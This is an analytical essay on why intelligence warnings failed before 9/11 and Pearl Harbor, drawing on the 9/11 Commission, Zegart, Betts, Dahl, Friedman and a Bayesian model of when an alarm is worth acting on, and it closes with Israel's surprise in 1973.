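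## What was known before 9/11

In their annual survey of threats, issued in early 2001, American intelligence agencies put international terrorism first and singled out Osama bin Laden's group. Responsible Statecraft (2021), an online foreign policy magazine, therefore calls their work a strategic success and a tactical failure, because they did not uncover the plot. That seems right, but the agencies came closer to the plot than it suggests. By late August 2001 the CIA and the FBI had the names of two future hijackers and knew that both had entered the United States. The immigration service was also holding a man, in fact a member of al-Qaeda, who had paid for lessons on a Boeing 747 simulator.

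### Earlier plots and attacks

The FBI and federal prosecutors treated the 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center as a crime, tracked down its organizer, Ramzi Yousef, and brought him to trial. The 9/11 Commission thought this success led many people to underrate the threat. The public remembered Yousef's ingenuity less than it remembered an accomplice who kept returning to the rental office for his $400 truck deposit.

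In early 1995 another accomplice, Abdul Hakim Murad, told Philippine authorities about a plot to bomb airliners. He also said that he and Yousef had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters, and the authorities reported this to the CIA. That July, in a joint assessment called a National Intelligence Estimate, American intelligence agencies forecast terrorist attacks inside the United States. They listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable targets.

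U.S. intelligence agencies expected the terrorist threat to come from loose, temporary groups. According to *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, they learned in 1996 and 1997 that bin Laden ran his own organization, with its own commanders and targets. Yet the 1997 update to their national estimate on terrorism gave him three sentences in six pages and did not mention al-Qaeda. They completed no other national estimate on terrorism before the attacks.

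In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. That month the intelligence agencies received a report that Libyans wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center. In September a man walked into an American consulate in East Asia and described a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into a US city. Nobody could corroborate either story. On December 4 the CIA told President Bill Clinton that bin Laden was involved in planning a traditional hijacking to free prisoners such as Omar Abdel Rahman, the "Blind Sheikh." An American court had jailed Abdel Rahman over a plot to blow up sites in New York.

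On the same day, George Tenet, who ran the CIA and nominally led the other intelligence agencies, wrote to his deputies about al-Qaeda: "We are at war." The memo had little effect. The director of the NSA thought it applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies.

Al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen in October 2000, and neither Clinton nor President George W. Bush retaliated before September 11. Before the attacks that day, the group and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, complained a week before the attacks that some in the government implicitly treated al-Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months.

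The Hart-Rudman Commission was a bipartisan panel on national security. In *Spying Blind*, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) recounts that in January 2001 the panel found that the government's institutions had changed little since the Cold War and that the country was exceptionally vulnerable to catastrophic terrorism at home. This strategic warning was public, but it contained nothing a police officer or an airline could act on.

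### The summer of 2001

In the spring and summer of 2001 the CIA and its partners collected more reports of coming attacks than ever before. The 9/11 Commission's chapter *The System Was Blinking Red* follows these months almost day by day and takes its title from Tenet's description of them. In late June the agencies forecast "spectacular" attacks with many casualties, and Clarke told Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that he expected one or more in July. But the reports contained few details of time, place, method or target, and most indicated attacks overseas. The Commission could not be certain that they had anything to do with the September 11 plot, so it is unclear whether they should count as signals of it.

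The government responded energetically abroad. It closed the embassy in Yemen, moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain and worked with some 20 countries to disrupt al-Qaeda cells. At home it did very little. On July 5 the CIA briefed officials from the immigration service, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Coast Guard and other agencies, who left believing they could not send warnings to their field offices. Two weeks later Thomas Pickard, the acting director of the FBI, told his field offices to have evidence teams ready in case of an attack, but did not ask them to look for a plot.

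The Commission blamed a gap between foreign and domestic agencies. The CIA and the military were watching for foreign threats to Americans overseas, while the domestic agencies were waiting for evidence of sleeper cells already in the country. Nobody was looking for foreigners who would come to attack a target in the United States.

Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. CIA analysts responded with an item titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US" in the August 6 President's Daily Brief, a secret digest for the president and a handful of senior officials. It was the 36th item on bin Laden or al-Qaeda that year and the first about an attack at home. Much of it concerned events between 1997 and 1999, including an uncorroborated report of a plan to hijack an aircraft and bargain for the Blind Sheikh's release. The analysts added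 that the FBI had seen suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings or other attacks and was conducting about 70 investigations related to bin Laden.

Bush later told the Commission that the item was historical and that he had found the 70 investigations heartening. Calling the item historical is fair to most of the text, but not to the title or the sentence about hijackings. According to Zegart, the suspicious activity included Yemeni tourists taking photographs in New York. The version sent to a wider group of officials the next day left out the hijackings and the investigations, and the White House held no meeting on the subject.

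### Phoenix and Minneapolis

Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, had noticed by July that an unusual number of people under investigation were attending flight schools in Arizona. On July 10 he sent a memo to six officials at headquarters and two agents in New York, saying that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He proposed that the FBI list the schools, contact them, ask for visa information on their applicants and discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies. Headquarters managers did not see the memo until after the attacks, and the FBI never sent it to the CIA. Williams was thinking of bombs on planes rather than suicide pilots. The Commission doubted that acting on his memo would have exposed the plot, but thought it might have prepared the FBI for its next case.

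That case began on August 15, when a flight school told the FBI's Minneapolis office about Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn how to take off and land a 747. He had $32,000 in the bank that he could not plausibly explain. The agents suspected he was planning a hijacking, and the immigration service detained him for overstaying his visa. The agents sought an intelligence warrant to search his laptop, but to get one they had to connect him to a foreign power or terrorist group. French officials linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI headquarters did not think that was enough.

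During the argument, a Minneapolis supervisor told a headquarters agent that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. The agent replied that this would not happen. Tenet learned of the arrest on August 23, in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly," but regarded it as the FBI's business. Pickard, who was then running the FBI, did not learn of the arrest until September 11.

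Two days after the attacks, Britain supplied intelligence that Moussaoui had been at an al-Qaeda training camp. Ahmed Ressam, an Algerian, also recognized him from the camps. Customs officers had caught Ressam in December 1999 on his way to bomb Los Angeles airport. He had been cooperating with American investigators for months, but nobody had asked him about Moussaoui before the attacks.

### The two men in San Diego

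The CIA's best chance to uncover the plot came through Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, who later helped hijack Flight 77. In late 1999 the NSA analyzed communications about men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem, and officials suspected that "something nefarious might be afoot." The NSA could have worked out Nawaf's surname from its own database, but it waited for other agencies to ask, and none did.

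In January 2000 the CIA watched the future hijackers Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi meet other al-Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur. It photographed Mihdhar and learned his full name, his passport number and the fact that he held a US visa. It did not tell the FBI about the visa or put him on the State Department's watchlist, which could have alerted consulates and border officers. The CIA lost the group when they flew to Bangkok, but the head of its al-Qaeda unit kept telling his superiors that the tracking was continuing. Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles on January 15. In March the CIA received a cable reporting Hazmi's flight. Several people there opened it, but none of them acted on it.

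The two men moved to San Diego, used their real names and lived for a time with an FBI informant. Mihdhar left the country in June 2000. The following January, a source identified a man in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur as someone who had helped direct the *Cole* bombing. This gave the CIA much more reason to suspect Mihdhar, but it did not resume its search for him.

On June 11, 2001, FBI agents working on the *Cole* case met a CIA analyst in New York, looked at the Kuala Lumpur photographs and asked why anyone had been following these people. The analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's trip to Los Angeles but mentioned neither. He later said he was not authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar got a new visa, and he returned to the United States on July 4.

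An FBI analyst on loan to the CIA finally pieced the story together. A colleague had asked her to reread the old cables in her free time, and on August 21 she found the one about Hazmi's flight. Three days later, Hazmi and Mihdhar were on the watchlist. The FBI assigned the search to its New York office as "routine," which allowed 30 days for a response, and the office gave it to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. An experienced agent on the *Cole* case wanted to help, but another FBI analyst mistakenly told him that "the wall," the rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations, did not allow it. He replied in an email that "someday someone will die." After the attacks, one of the *Cole* investigators took only hours to find Mihdhar's correct address in San Diego.

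### The Commission's four failures

The Commission sorted the causes into failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It used "imagination" partly to mean grasping the scale of the threat. Clinton and Bush both knew that bin Laden was dangerous, but the Commission did not believe they understood how many people he might kill, or how soon. Even Clarke, in a memo urging Rice to picture the day after an attack, wrote of hundreds of dead Americans rather than thousands.

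This led to the failure of policy. Invading Afghanistan seemed far out of proportion to the threat, and officials hardly considered any option between that and firing cruise missiles. Every year from 1998 to 2001, they warned the Taliban, Afghanistan's rulers, that the United States would hold them responsible for further attacks, but did not follow through after the attack on the *Cole*.

Under capabilities, the Commission argued that the government had confronted al-Qaeda with institutions left over from the Cold War. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had as many as 13 plans for striking bin Laden and recommended none of them. Under management, it described cases like the one in San Diego, where many officials each did part of the work and nobody was in charge. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who order tests and prescribe drugs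 without an attending physician.

The 9/11 Commission's most original proposal was to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination." Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence officers had developed a method for this, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. They thought through how an enemy might launch a surprise attack, identified the signs the most dangerous attacks would produce, collected information on those signs, and prepared defenses or at least a way to get earlier warning.

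An analyst planning an aircraft attack from al-Qaeda's point of view would soon have noticed that the group had never had a suicide operative who could fly a large jet, and would have to find or train one. Analysts would then have known to watch for interest in flight lessons and simulators, and somebody would have been looking for reports like those from Phoenix and Minneapolis. Meanwhile, aviation officials could have considered stronger cockpit doors and new instructions for crews.

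The example is persuasive partly because the Commission knew in hindsight which scenario to pick. Clarke testified that a warning of suicide hijackings would have been one more theory among at least tens of thousands of threat reports. The method also has no rule for choosing which dangers to study. Still, terrorists had already used trucks and a boat in suicide attacks, so aircraft should have been near the top of a fairly short list. Watching flight schools would also have cost little.

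### Zegart's organizational explanation

Zegart asks why capable people who were worried about al-Qaeda kept mishandling what they knew. She blames the structure, culture and incentives that the CIA and the FBI had kept from the Cold War, and thinks politicians and journalists have focused far too much on individuals.

Her account of the search for Mihdhar shows how the three causes worked together. The FBI consisted of 56 largely independent field offices, so only one of them was given the search. FBI culture valued solving past crimes above preventing future ones, so an analyst who was worried enough to call New York in advance still marked the request "routine." Agents advanced their careers through convictions, so the search was assigned to an agent barely out of his first year. For months, the New York bin Laden squad had only one agent working on intelligence about future plots, and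 he called himself its "leper."

The CIA had similar trouble. For most of its history, it had little reason to keep foreign terrorists out of the United States, and before 2001 it had no formal training or set procedure for putting them on a watchlist. Zegart adds in the Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again* that more than 50 CIA officials had access to the information about Mihdhar and Hazmi.

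Zegart counts 23 missed opportunities to penetrate or disrupt the plot, eleven at the CIA and twelve at the FBI. The 9/11 Commission listed ten. The difference comes mostly from how they divide up the same events. Eight of the eleven CIA cases concern the Kuala Lumpur meeting and the people who attended it. In seven of the twelve FBI cases, such as Pickard's conference call, a warning could have led the bureau to search its own files but did not.

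Zegart also argues that missing all eleven opportunities, rather than some, shows that something basic was broken at the CIA. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because whenever an attack succeeds, the defenders have missed every chance to prevent it. If the CIA had taken one of the eleven and stopped the plot, there would have been no attack and so no list of missed opportunities.

Zegart has a much better answer to the charge of hindsight bias. Between 1991 and 2001, a dozen unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies. The agencies fully adopted 35 of them, and 268 led to no action. In *9/11*, a blog post replying to readers, she cites these as 340 reasons why her criticism does not depend on knowing the outcome (Zegart 2007). The recommendations show that people in Washington knew about the defects before the attacks, but not that fixing them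 would have stopped this plot.

Defenders of the agencies usually cite Roberta Wohlstetter's point that signals are hard to separate from noise. A former head of FBI counterterrorism recalled that threats to malls, power plants and public figures arrived every day. Zegart replies that the CIA had already identified the Kuala Lumpur meeting as a signal, and had thought it important enough to keep the national security adviser and the heads of the CIA and the FBI informed. The signal, she writes, "was found and then lost." Her reply is strong for Mihdhar and Hazmi but weaker for the Phoenix memo, which hardly anyone had picked out as important.

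Clarke thinks individuals mattered more. In December 1999, when the government feared attacks around the millennium, senior officials met daily at the White House, and he believes the same pressure in 2001 would have brought out what FBI agents already knew. Zegart points out that the main success of the millennium period, Ressam's arrest, did not result from the meetings. The customs inspector who stopped him had found him fidgety and had heard of no specific threat. The Commission agreed about the arrest but thought the publicity afterward made people across the country more watchful. There was no comparable publicity in the summer of 2001, when nearly all the warnings were secret.

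### Was it a failure of imagination?

The phrase also fits 1941. Dower notes that the majority on the congressional Pearl Harbor committee wrote in 1946 that, with "greater imagination" and more respect for intelligence, someone should have seen the harbor as a likely target.

The best evidence suggests that before 9/11 no agency saw the use of an airliner as a weapon as part of its job. The FAA dealt with hijackings, but expected them to end in negotiation. In 1999 its analysts listed a suicide hijacking among bin Laden's options, but called it a last resort because it offered no chance to negotiate for prisoners. The CIA dealt with suicide bombers, mostly abroad. NORAD, which defended North American airspace, looked only for planes coming from overseas. It considered an exercise in which such a plane hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as distracting and too unrealistic. A 1996 commission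 on aviation security, led by Vice President Al Gore, consulted widely but did not mention suicide hijackings.

But these examples also show that people had thought of such an attack. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, filled it with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but had no procedure for getting the president's orders on what the pilots could do, and the exercise did not settle the matter. On August 24, 2001, the CIA described Moussaoui in a cable as a possible "suicide hijacker." The Commission wrote that such an attack was "imaginable, and imagined." What it called a failure of imagination was largely that no one had the job of turning the idea into precautions, which is close to Zegart's explanation.

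In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI*, Sean Lawson (2026), who has written a book on exaggerated fears of cyberattack, argues that officials in the 1990s imagined too much rather than too little. He says they were so preoccupied with cyber, chemical and biological terrorism that they did not know where to direct their attention. Lawson worked on a database of chemical and biological incidents as an intern in 1999, and he now uses the argument against warnings about AI.

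The Commission's findings partly support Lawson. It concluded that the methods for avoiding surprise attack had not failed but "were not really tried" against al-Qaeda, except that the agencies had used them to study its work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But not everyone shared this preoccupation. The head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center until 1999 played down catastrophic terrorism of every kind, including chemical and biological attacks. Lawson's argument also cannot explain what happened once the agencies were looking at the right people. Putting a known associate of al-Qaeda on a watchlist did not require them to imagine an airliner as a missile or to stop worrying about anthrax.

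### 1941 and 2001 compared

A point-by-point comparison of Pearl Harbor and 9/11 shows both similarities and differences, though people often describe the two attacks as the same failure. The Hoover Institution essay that compares the warnings before each attack argues that many of the causes of the 1941 failure were present again in 2001.

| | 1941 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic warning | War with Japan, probably within days | A major al-Qaeda attack, date unknown |
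| Tactical warning | A request for ship positions, then a submarine and a radar contact on the last morning | No time, target or method, but two hijackers' names and a flight student in custody |
| Who held the pieces | Washington had the decoded messages and kept most of them from Hawaii | The CIA had the names, and FBI field offices had the flight-school leads |
| Dominant expectation | Attack in Southeast Asia, sabotage in Hawaii | Attack overseas, hijackers who would bargain |
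| Action available | Put fighters, guns and ships on alert | Find two men, search a laptop, secure cockpits |

The claim holds best for expectations. In both 1941 and 2001, officials were confident that an attack was coming and looked for it abroad. History News Network's *Could 9-11 Have Been Predicted?* (2002) applies Thomas Schelling's phrase "a poverty of expectations" to both attacks. Schelling meant a preoccupation with dangers that are familiar rather than likely. The two cases still differ, because Japan did attack Southeast Asia, so the 1941 forecast was incomplete rather than wrong.

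Strategic warning was good in both cases but more urgent in 1941, when Washington sent its commanders an explicit war warning ten days before the attack. In late July 2001, Clarke reported that the surge of intelligence about an imminent attack had stopped, though he still expected an attack later.

The claim does not hold for how information moved. In 1941 the most important intelligence was in Washington and did not reach the commanders in the field. In 2001 field agents in Phoenix and Minneapolis had the right suspicions but could not interest headquarters, while the CIA kept what it knew from FBI investigators. Sending more of Washington's secrets to the field would have helped Admiral Kimmel but not Williams, whose problem was that nobody above him read his memo.

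Pooling intelligence would probably have done more good in 2001 than in 1941. In 1941 American codebreakers could not read Japan's naval messages, so even an analyst with every decoded message in Washington would not have known where the carriers were. Before September 11 the agencies already had enough information to look for two of the hijackers by name.

The two cases differed most in what officials could have done. Kimmel and General Short could have reduced their losses by going on alert, but could not have stopped Japan from launching the raid. In 2001 no domestic agency had a plan for an attack from abroad, and a general alert would not have stopped hijackers with small knives unless someone had also rethought what hijackers might want. Arresting the right people, however, might have prevented the attack. The Commission thought that watchlisting Mihdhar and Hazmi would probably not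 have been enough, since neither was a pilot and al-Qaeda had coped when other operatives failed to enter the country. But if the FBI had found them in late August, it could have held them on immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case. The Commission believed that their detention could have derailed the plan, but that finding them in time would have taken luck as well as skill.

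## Why warnings often fail to produce action

Officials who receive a warning rarely know whether it is true, and acting on it always takes time, people or equipment. Daily searches from Hawaii would have worn out Admiral Kimmel's planes and crews, and FBI agents sent to look for Mihdhar would have had to leave other cases. An official who does nothing may therefore have made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. To distinguish this from negligence, one has to ask how likely the danger seemed at the time, and how the resources needed to act compared with the loss that acting might have prevented.

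### When a warning is worth acting on

*Bayes' rule*, a standard result in probability theory, gives the probability of an event after new evidence arrives. If A is an attack today and W is a warning, then:

P(A given W) = P(W given A) × P(A) ÷ P(W)

P(W), the overall chance of a warning, includes both true and false ones.

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000. A detector, such as a radar station or a team of analysts, gives an alarm on 90 percent of the days with an attack and on 5 percent of the quiet days. The chance of a true alarm on a given day is 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.0009, and the chance of a false one is 0.999 × 0.05, or 0.04995. When an alarm sounds, the probability of an attack is therefore 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.04995), or about 1.8 percent. That is almost 18 times the usual probability, but quiet days are so common that nearly all of the roughly 19 alarms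 a year are false.

Responding to an alarm is worthwhile on average when the probability of an attack is greater than C ÷ L, where C is the cost of responding and L is the loss it would avert. If the loss is 500 times the cost, the threshold is 0.2 percent. An alarm is then well worth acting on, even if it is false about 98 times in 100. Staying on alert every day would not be worthwhile, because the ordinary daily risk is only 0.1 percent. Over 1,000 days, a commander who answers every alarm goes on alert about 51 times and prevents, on average, losses equal to the cost of 450 alerts.

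L includes only the losses that action can still prevent, so it usually shrinks as the attack approaches. When the Opana radar picked up the Japanese planes, an attack was far more probable than it had been on November 27, but less than an hour remained. That was enough time to man guns and get some fighters into the air, but not to take the fleet to sea.

### How false alarms wear out the response

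In this example, there is an even chance that the commander's first 39 alarms, about two years' worth, will all be false. Crews will lose sleep and training each time.

Nineteen false alarms in a year without an attack are a poor reason to ignore the next alarm, though few people see this after so many wasted nights. A useful detector and a worthless one that sounded at random just as often would leave almost the same record that year, so the commander can learn very little from the record about which kind of detector it is.

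Some of the weariness is justified, because the burden of each alert grows as aircraft break down, crews tire and training falls behind. If each alert became nine times as burdensome as the first, the threshold would rise to 1.8 percent, and answering the alarms would no longer be clearly worthwhile.

The people who give warnings also have reason to hold back. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) repeats a story about a man who worked in the British Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950. Every year, colleagues brought him predictions of war. "I denied it each time," he reputedly said. "I was only wrong twice." Nearly all his forecasts were right, but the two he got wrong were presumably about the two world wars.

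A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim's point that if analysts predict an attack and the enemy cancels the attack because it has lost the element of surprise, the prediction will seem to have been wrong. The analysts may then lose credibility even though their warning prevented a war.

### A model of the decision in 1941

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) applies this kind of reasoning to the ten days before Pearl Harbor. Starting on November 27, a hypothetical Navy analyst revises her estimates every twelve hours and decides each time whether to send an alert or wait for more information.

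The analyst begins with six possible targets for Japan's carriers: Oahu, Manila Bay in the Philippines, Singapore and the Kra Peninsula, Borneo, Thailand, and the Kuril Islands north of Japan. From documents of the time, Blum and Paté-Cornell estimated an initial probability of 6.2 percent for Oahu and 55.3 percent for Manila Bay. The breakdown of negotiations and a report that Japanese task forces were gathering raised these to 9.5 and 85.5 percent. For each target, she considers it equally likely that the carriers have orders to go at once or to take their time.

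The model next estimates when the Japanese carriers could reach their target. It divides the Pacific into triangles with sides of 648 nautical miles, the distance a fleet covers in a day at 27 knots. The carriers start at Sasebo, a naval base in southern Japan, where American intelligence placed them on November 26, and they tend to move toward their target. In any half-day, they have a 5 percent chance of staying in the same triangle if their orders are urgent and a 40 percent chance if they are not. The crisis begins when they come within 300 miles of the target.

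The analyst then takes account of the evidence, which is that nobody hears the carriers' radios. Blum and Paté-Cornell compare this to the dog in a Sherlock Holmes story whose failure to bark was a clue. They set the probability of hearing nothing during a given half-day as follows:

| Where the carriers are | Probability of silence |
|---|---|
| Japanese home waters, or the open Pacific away from likely targets | 0.8 |
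| Near one of the six targets | 0.5 |
| Near China or the Japanese-held islands of the central Pacific | 0.2 |

These figures hold only if at least one of two American listening stations was working. The analyst considers one of them 90 percent reliable and the other 70 percent. If neither was working, the silence would not be evidence of anything.

The Japanese carriers' radio silence was equally likely whether they were in port or crossing the empty northern Pacific. It was less likely if they were already near Manila, where the Americans had a better chance of hearing them. Carriers sailing straight for the Philippines would soon have been that close, so as the silence continued, it became more likely that they were either bound for Manila but had not hurried, or on their way to Oahu. Naval intelligence concluded only that they were still at home.

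Even so, an attack on Oahu never becomes probable in the model. On December 6, the estimated chance of one within a week was still only 2.5 percent.

Finally, the analyst weighs the losses from an attack against those from an alert. Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from an unexpected strike on Oahu at 1, the loss from one on Manila Bay at 0.1, and the loss from an alert for either place at 0.00001. The forces in Hawaii need two days' notice to respond properly. The analyst also has a reason not to act too early, because American leaders wanted to put off war while they reinforced the Philippines. The model therefore discounts future losses by 1.5 percent for each day of delay.

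With these numbers, the analyst should have sent an alert for Oahu on December 2, five days before the attack. On that date, the probability of an attack there was too low to show up on Blum and Paté-Cornell's graph.

This result depends heavily on the assumed costs. If an alert costs a hundred-thousandth of the loss, almost any chance of an attack justifies one, and the only question is how long it can wait. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how American leaders valued these outcomes, and they say they based the costs on their own sense of history. In their tests, small changes in the cost of an alert mattered less than changes in the assumed losses, but a large change could reverse the result. If an alert had cost 1 percent of the loss, the simple threshold would have been a 1 percent chance of attack. On December 5 the model put the chance of an attack on Oahu within four days at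 half a percent, too low to justify an alert.

The analyst could also consider Oahu only because Blum and Paté-Cornell had put it on her list. The other five places came from an Army study that did not mention Hawaii. Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that their method gives alerts only for crises that someone has already imagined, and that it cannot show an analyst when her initial probabilities are wrong. The method also required about 14,000 estimates, although simple rules generated most of them.

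Still, the model supports the view that an analyst in 1941 who thought an attack on Manila nine times as likely as one on Hawaii could have alerted Hawaii without changing that estimate. The Navy's war warning listed the places where it expected an attack. It could also have listed the places where an attack was unlikely but would do the most harm.

### Is some surprise inevitable?

Betts, a political scientist who has advised American intelligence agencies, argues that no reform will eliminate surprise. Evidence is ambiguous, leaders have little time, and reforms weaken as people forget the failure that prompted them. He thinks major failures come mostly from how leaders interpret information, rather than from analysts missing it. The usual remedies therefore either are impractical or create new problems. For instance, analysts who always prepare for the worst case will produce many false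 alarms.

Betts shows that it is hard to learn the right lesson from a failure, because a rule that would have helped in one case would have done harm in another. In the 1974 crisis over Cyprus, American officials paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war they had made the opposite mistake, ignoring signs of an attack because these contradicted analysts' finished judgment that war was unlikely.

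Betts later expanded the argument into a book. According to the CIA's review, *Enemies of Intelligence*, he says policymakers cannot demand both a range of opinions and a single agreed view, or analysis that is both honest about complexity and unambiguous. He still favors reform, but in small steps. FAS's *In Print* (2007) quotes his "awful truth" that even the best intelligence systems "will have big failures."

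Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes the paradox in Betts's work that accurate signals are always present before a major failure, yet such failures are inevitable. The two claims are compatible because a large agency will usually have some evidence for almost anything that happens, along with evidence for many things that don't happen.

Organizational reformers such as Zegart and the 9/11 Commission can accept that some failures are inevitable and still argue that a particular one was avoidable. The CIA could have created a procedure for watchlisting men like Mihdhar without any deep dilemma. Betts's theory also does not establish how often failures must happen. If better organization could halve their number, it would be well worth having, even if some disasters still occurred.

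### Dahl's comparison of successes and failures

Erik Dahl, a former Navy intelligence officer, objects that both sides have mostly studied failures. In a 2008 Belfer Center policy brief, *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, he argues that intelligence prevents an attack when the warning is precise and the leaders who receive it are willing to listen. More imagination and reorganization do little to make warnings more precise or leaders more receptive.

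Some of his comparisons are between closely matched cases. In February 1993 the FBI and the New York authorities failed to stop the truck bomb at the World Trade Center. A few months later, the same agencies broke up a plot to bomb the United Nations headquarters, two tunnels and other landmarks in New York. They had an informant among the plotters, whom they arrested mixing fuel and fertilizer in steel drums. Nobody had reorganized the agencies in between, but the bombing had made officials look for similar groups and take reports about them seriously.

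Dahl's 2013 book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, six months later. Before Midway, the Navy had specific intelligence about Japan's plans, and its commanders, who remembered Pearl Harbor, acted on it. Herman Reinhold, who reviewed the book for Air University Press, found this the most convincing evidence for Dahl's argument but thought Dahl treated nine other military cases too briefly.

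*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) covers 176 unsuccessful terrorist plots against Americans between 1987 and October 2010. Of these, 15 failed in the attempt, the plotters called off nine, and 24 failed for unknown reasons. The authorities or other outside forces stopped the remaining 128, of which 89 were domestic. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped stop 66 of those 89. Intercepted calls and internet messages helped stop only 11, though several methods could contribute to the same case.

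One of the tips came from an electronics store in New Jersey, where a group of men took a videotape to be copied in January 2006. An employee saw that it showed men firing guns and chanting, and the store called the police. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months, then arrested the men when some of them tried to buy machine guns. A jury convicted five of conspiring to kill soldiers at the Fort Dix army base.

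Bayes' rule helps explain why such sources are so useful. Suppose the detector in the earlier example gave a false alarm on only one quiet day in 2,000, instead of one in 20. Alarms would then come about once every two years, and each would mean a 64 percent chance of an attack, so few officials would ignore one.

Dahl acknowledges that because he collected only plots that failed, he cannot show that informants and tips were absent from the ones that succeeded. Two of the September 11 hijackers lived for a time with an FBI informant in San Diego, and this did not prevent the attacks. Some of the failed plots might also have failed without any intervention. The comparisons with 1993 and Midway are better evidence, but there are few of them.

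His two conditions are also not quite enough, because leaders need something effective to do as well as a reason to do it. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, recounts that American and British intelligence warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months before it began in February 2022. France and Germany did not believe the warning. Washington did, but Russia still invaded. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, the response did not match the warning's clarity or urgency. Reinhold similarly argues that the United States probably could not have prevented the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, even with better warning.

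Reformers can reply that if a bombing made officials receptive in 1993, the problem is how to make them receptive without one. Regular exercises, a clear owner for each threat and protected channels for dissent are attempts to do this. Dahl's evidence shows that agencies can succeed without such changes, but not that the changes are useless.

### How well officials judge uncertainty

The threshold rule also assumes that officials can estimate probabilities reasonably well. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested this on 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners who were attending military colleges in Canada, the United States and Europe. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements about international affairs was true. One statement was about whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the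 rest of the world combined. In all, the officials made 63,130 judgments.

The officials were far too confident. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only about 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman also scored them by the squared difference between each estimate and the truth, so lower scores are better. Answering "50 percent" to every question would score 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 percent of officials did worse than 0.250.

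The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement they were shown was true. For some questions, Friedman gave half of them a statement, such as that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and gave the other half its opposite. The average probabilities for the two statements should have added up to 100 percent, but they added up to 110. This suggests that an official who asks only "Will they attack?" will tend to overestimate the chance of an attack, and should also consider other explanations of the same evidence.

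Overconfidence can lead officials to exaggerate a threat they have been thinking about, but it can also lead them to dismiss one too firmly. Statements they gave only a 10 percent chance turned out to be true 32 percent of the time. If a danger warrants action at a probability of 20 percent, that error would keep them from acting when they should.

Overconfidence is at least partly treatable. Friedman randomly chose some officials to spend about two minutes reading a short description of how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. Lower scores are better, so this was an improvement, but it was still worse than the score they would have received by answering "50 percent" to every question.

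The results apply best to quick, intuitive judgments, since officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision. More careful work can err in the opposite direction. An earlier study, which Friedman cites, found that Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident across 1,514 forecasts. His advice to move estimates closer to 50 percent suits statements like those in his survey but not the daily chance of a rare attack, because anyone who raised a risk of 1 in 1,000 to 40 percent would always be on alert.

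### Israel in 1973 and 2023

Israel's experience is hard for every side of this debate to explain, because its leaders took the threat of surprise attack very seriously and the country still suffered two of the worst in modern history.

In the spring of 1973, reports indicated that Egypt would attack Israel in mid-May. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, prepared for war at considerable expense, although the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought an attack unlikely. No attack came, and according to Betts, Elazar lost credibility as a result. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and in October, when he was right, he could not persuade his colleagues. The Israeli command thought war less likely in October than it had in May.

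By then Zeira's officers had a theory that Israelis later called "the Concept." Copple describes it as an informal checklist in which Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter Israeli strikes deep inside its territory. Since Egypt did not yet have these, analysts could explain away its preparations. They were watching Egypt's airfields because its military doctrine called for opening a war with air strikes, but Egypt had decided to begin by sending ground forces across the Suez Canal.

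Egypt also made the warning signs less informative by deliberately raising the false-alarm rate. Since the late 1960s it had held yearly exercises near the canal, so Israeli analysts grew used to seeing troops mass there and then leave. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilizing reservists for another exercise, and on October 4 it publicly released 20,000 of them. Dahl mentions that some British officials thought al-Qaeda might similarly be flooding Britain with plots to overwhelm its defenses.

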